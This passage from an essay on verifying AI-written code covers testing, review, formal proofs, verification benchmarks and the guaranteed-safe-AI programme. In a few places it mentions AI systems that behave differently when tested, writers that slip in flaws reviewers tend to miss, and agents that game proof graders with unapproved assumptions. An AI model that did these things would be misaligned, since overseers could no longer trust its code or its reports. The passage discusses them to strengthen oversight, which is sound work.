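Premise 5 is that people can check a learned program without trusting whatever wrote it, just as they can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author. In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, Skalse relates this to a distinction in computer science between problems whose solutions are easy to check once found and harder problems whose solutions may not be easy to check.

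Some claims about a program can be proved from its text alone. For example, a proof could show that `step`, the program for the room with the key, never moves an agent in the room to a square outside 0 to 4 and never opens the door for an agent without the key. But the code alone cannot prove that `step` predicts the room correctly, because that also depends on how the room behaves. Someone could write out the room's rules and prove that the program follows them, but those rules are what the learner was supposed to discover. Checking whether a learned world model is true therefore requires observing the world it describes.

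### Agreement with recorded data

Replay verification doesn't require trusting the writer, provided that the records are genuine. Its weakness is that many programs fit the same records. For example, if the rule for when the closed door opens can depend only on the agent's square and whether the agent has the key, there are ten possible situations. In each one, trying the door either opens it or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules.

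Suppose the agent has tried the door on square 4 with and without the key, and on square 0 without it. Each result rules out half of the remaining rules, which leaves 128. In each of the seven untried situations, the door opens under 64 of these rules and stays shut under the other 64. The records alone therefore give no reason to expect one result over the other in an untried situation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

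A learner that prefers short programs will pick one of the simplest of the 128 rules, which is often a good guess. A writer we don't trust could pick any of them, including one that opens the door on square 2, and still pass the replay. A strict limit on length would exclude many of the odd rules, but an extra exception adds little to the length of a large program.

Testing a program on new cases helps, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million without one. Over three million miles, that chance falls to 5%. The conclusion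 also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. If a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, more tests won't reveal how it behaves the rest of the time.

Software tests also miss many errors. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and used them to check repairs by Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some other input. A writer that was trying to get a faulty program past the tests would presumably succeed more often.

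### Review by people and other models

A reviewer can notice a problem that no test covers, such as a missing `and has_key`, but reading code is slow. Language models wrote the 780,000-line Rust version of Bun in 11 days. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read it. *Formal Disco* (2026) describes manual review as infeasible at the speed AI now writes code.

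Reviewers also miss flaws. If each of three independent reviewers overlooks any given flaw 30% of the time, all three will overlook it 2.7% of the time. If the program has 100 such flaws, the chance that at least one gets past all three is about 94%. Real reviewers are also not independent, especially if they are copies of the same language model. A writer that wants to hide a flaw can choose a kind that reviewers tend to miss, so the reviewers' record with honest mistakes will overstate how reliably they catch deliberate flaws.

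Even code that experts have studied for decades can contain serious flaws. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, which let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

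Models may become better reviewers than people, but we would still have to trust them when they report that a program has no flaws. If a model reports a flaw and gives an input that triggers it, anyone can check the report by running the program on that input.

### Proof-carrying code

A formal proof can give evidence that flaws of a certain kind are absent. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. They want people, with help from AI, to stay in charge of the specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. This checker can be small enough to read in full, and one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python.

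For the room, a one-line specification might be that for every state *s* and action *a*,

door_open(step(*s*, *a*)) ⇒ door_open(*s*) or has_key(*s*)

The specification means that the door is open after an action only if it was already open or the agent had the key. The proof has one case for each of the four actions. Moving left, moving right and taking the key never change the door, so if it is open afterwards, it was already open. Trying the door can open it only if `has_key` is true. If the writer deletes `and has_key` from the program, the specification becomes false. It then has no valid proof, so a sound checker will reject any proof the writer submits.

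In a room this small, we could run all 80 cases instead. A corridor of a million squares would have 16 million cases, but the same four-part proof would cover them all.

However, a program in which the door never opens also meets this specification, so we need a second line saying that an agent on square 4 with the key can open the door. Proving both lines would not reveal the faulty camera code that sets `has_key` to true whenever square 1 is empty, because the proof takes the value of `has_key` as given.

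Researchers can also prove properties of a network directly, which would make translating it into code unnecessary. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They tried many methods of proving a minimum accuracy for each network. The table shows averages for three of these methods.

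| Method of proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Calculations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the network's three main paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more detailed knowledge of those paths | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs relied on an incomplete understanding of how the network worked. Each proof therefore had to cover the worst possible combination of the unexplained influences, although in practice these did little harm. This problem is likely to get worse in larger networks. A program written in plain code has no such unexplained influences, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to prove something about it.

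### How well language models write verified code

Verifying software used to take a great deal of work. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. Language models could greatly reduce this work, and nobody has to trust them, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it.

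In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models had to turn formal specifications into programs with valid proofs. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates part of the proof, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies code in Rust, and 26.8% in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs. The rate for Lean was probably low because the models had trained on more proofs about mathematics than about code.

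Scores have risen quickly on DafnyBench, which asks models to restore missing proof hints in existing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models. In *WybeCoder* (2026), GPT-5 solved 64.6% of the problems in Verina, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, with 16 attempts at each problem.

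Large projects are still difficult for agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. Agents struggled most with properties that involved several parts of a project, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up shared results.

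Ye and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. An agent could add a convenient assumption and derive the result from it. Their grader rejects unapproved assumptions and copies into a fresh project only the parts that agents may edit. A set of rules and a language model are then used to check for subtler tricks, so even this check is not purely mechanical.

Specifications are often wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems with specifications written by people. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In the original evaluation, models completed one of the 161 problems from start to finish. The newer agents completed up to 59 by the same standard, and up to 96.2% of the problems without these errors.

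Models have similar trouble writing specifications for real software. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of their problems without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one. When it had to write its own, the advantage disappeared, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

In one example, a plotting program cut off part of a graph, so the repaired program had to calculate a box that fits tightly around all the points. The correct specification says that the box contains every point and that each side touches one. Without the second condition, a program could always return an enormous box and still have a valid proof that it meets the specification.

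### Guaranteed safe AI

The specifications so far describe what a program returns. For safety, we usually care about what happens in the world as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose what they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
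- A verifier produces a proof or other guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

With *W* for the world model and *S* for the specification, a typical guarantee has the form

P(the system violates *S* | *W*) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose the floor of our room is slippery. *W* says that each action fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and *S* requires the agent to open the door within seven actions. The quickest route takes six, so an agent that repeats any failed action can afford one failure. The chance of two or more failures in seven actions is just over 0.2%, so the verifier can guarantee the result for ε = 0.003.

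An executable world model could serve as *W*, and a person who can read it can look for missing rules. The AI system itself could still be a neural network if the verifier can prove enough about it.

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched, has £59 million to develop this approach and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, the programme cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were likely to gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems.

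The programme now focuses on tools that help AI agents write specifications and proofs, and on using such methods in cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan by the new director, Ammann, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so people will have to examine them carefully.

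ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a system, a separate team attacks it for a week, and then everyone reviews the results. ARIA included the attacks because a proof that a system meets its specification cannot reveal a gap in that specification.

### The modelled world and the real one

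In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Suppose someone spills water in the slippery room, and actions now fail 10% of the time. The proof is still valid for *W*, but the real chance of missing the deadline is 15%, about 50 times the guaranteed maximum.

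In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the approach to the models that engineers use for buildings and bridges. He also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Young similarly argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an outside concept such as harm must be incomplete.

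*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the objections from Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson as the two most substantive. A commenter beneath Dickson's essay replied that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are completely known. That is little help in a hospital, where nobody can calculate from the laws of particles whether a treatment will work. The commenter also made a stronger point, that although no method can verify every possible program, engineers can design systems to be easier to verify.

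The world model also doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to err on the side of caution, for example by assuming the failure rate could be as high as 10% even if the floor is usually dry. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. So an imperfect model can greatly improve safety. However, planning carries a risk that bridges don't, since a planner may choose an action precisely because the model wrongly predicts a good result.

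Ammann's plan includes monitoring the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the world model, a monitor can raise an alarm, and in some designs a simpler backup controller can take over. In the slippery room, several failures in a row would suggest that 1% is too low. Monitoring works well when small discrepancies appear before serious ones, but it can't prevent an accident that is itself the first discrepancy.

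### From a correct program to the system's actions

A program guarantees nothing about a system that doesn't use it, even if the program and its specification are perfect. In Skalse's plan, a network writes the program, and the program produces the output. If the network can also act directly, checking the program no longer covers everything the system does.

A program can also limit what a network does without choosing every action. This function could stand between a network and the controls in the room with the key:

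```python
def allowed(has_key, action):
    return action != "open" or has_key
```

The network proposes an action, and the controls carry it out only if the function returns a true value. As long as `has_key` is accurate and the network has no other way to reach the controls, a reader can tell that the network can't try the door without the key, even without understanding the network. Tegmark and Omohundro propose something similar for dangerous equipment, with secure hardware that refuses any action without a proof that the action meets the rules. Such a filter blocks forbidden actions but doesn't ensure that the agent does anything useful, so this one would allow an agent to walk back and forth all day.

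The program that people verify must also be the one that runs. Ma and colleagues verified versions of each repair in languages designed for proof, but the real software was in Python. No proof connected the two, so they relied on comparing their versions with the Python code on at least 100,000 inputs for each, and on having language models look for differences. Compilers and hardware can introduce further errors even if the code itself is verified.

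Rodionov's verification variant left a wider gap because its agent could choose moves without consulting its program. A proof about the program would therefore have guaranteed nothing about the agent's next move. Forcing every move through the program's planner would close the gap, but the agent would then lose any skill that only its network had.
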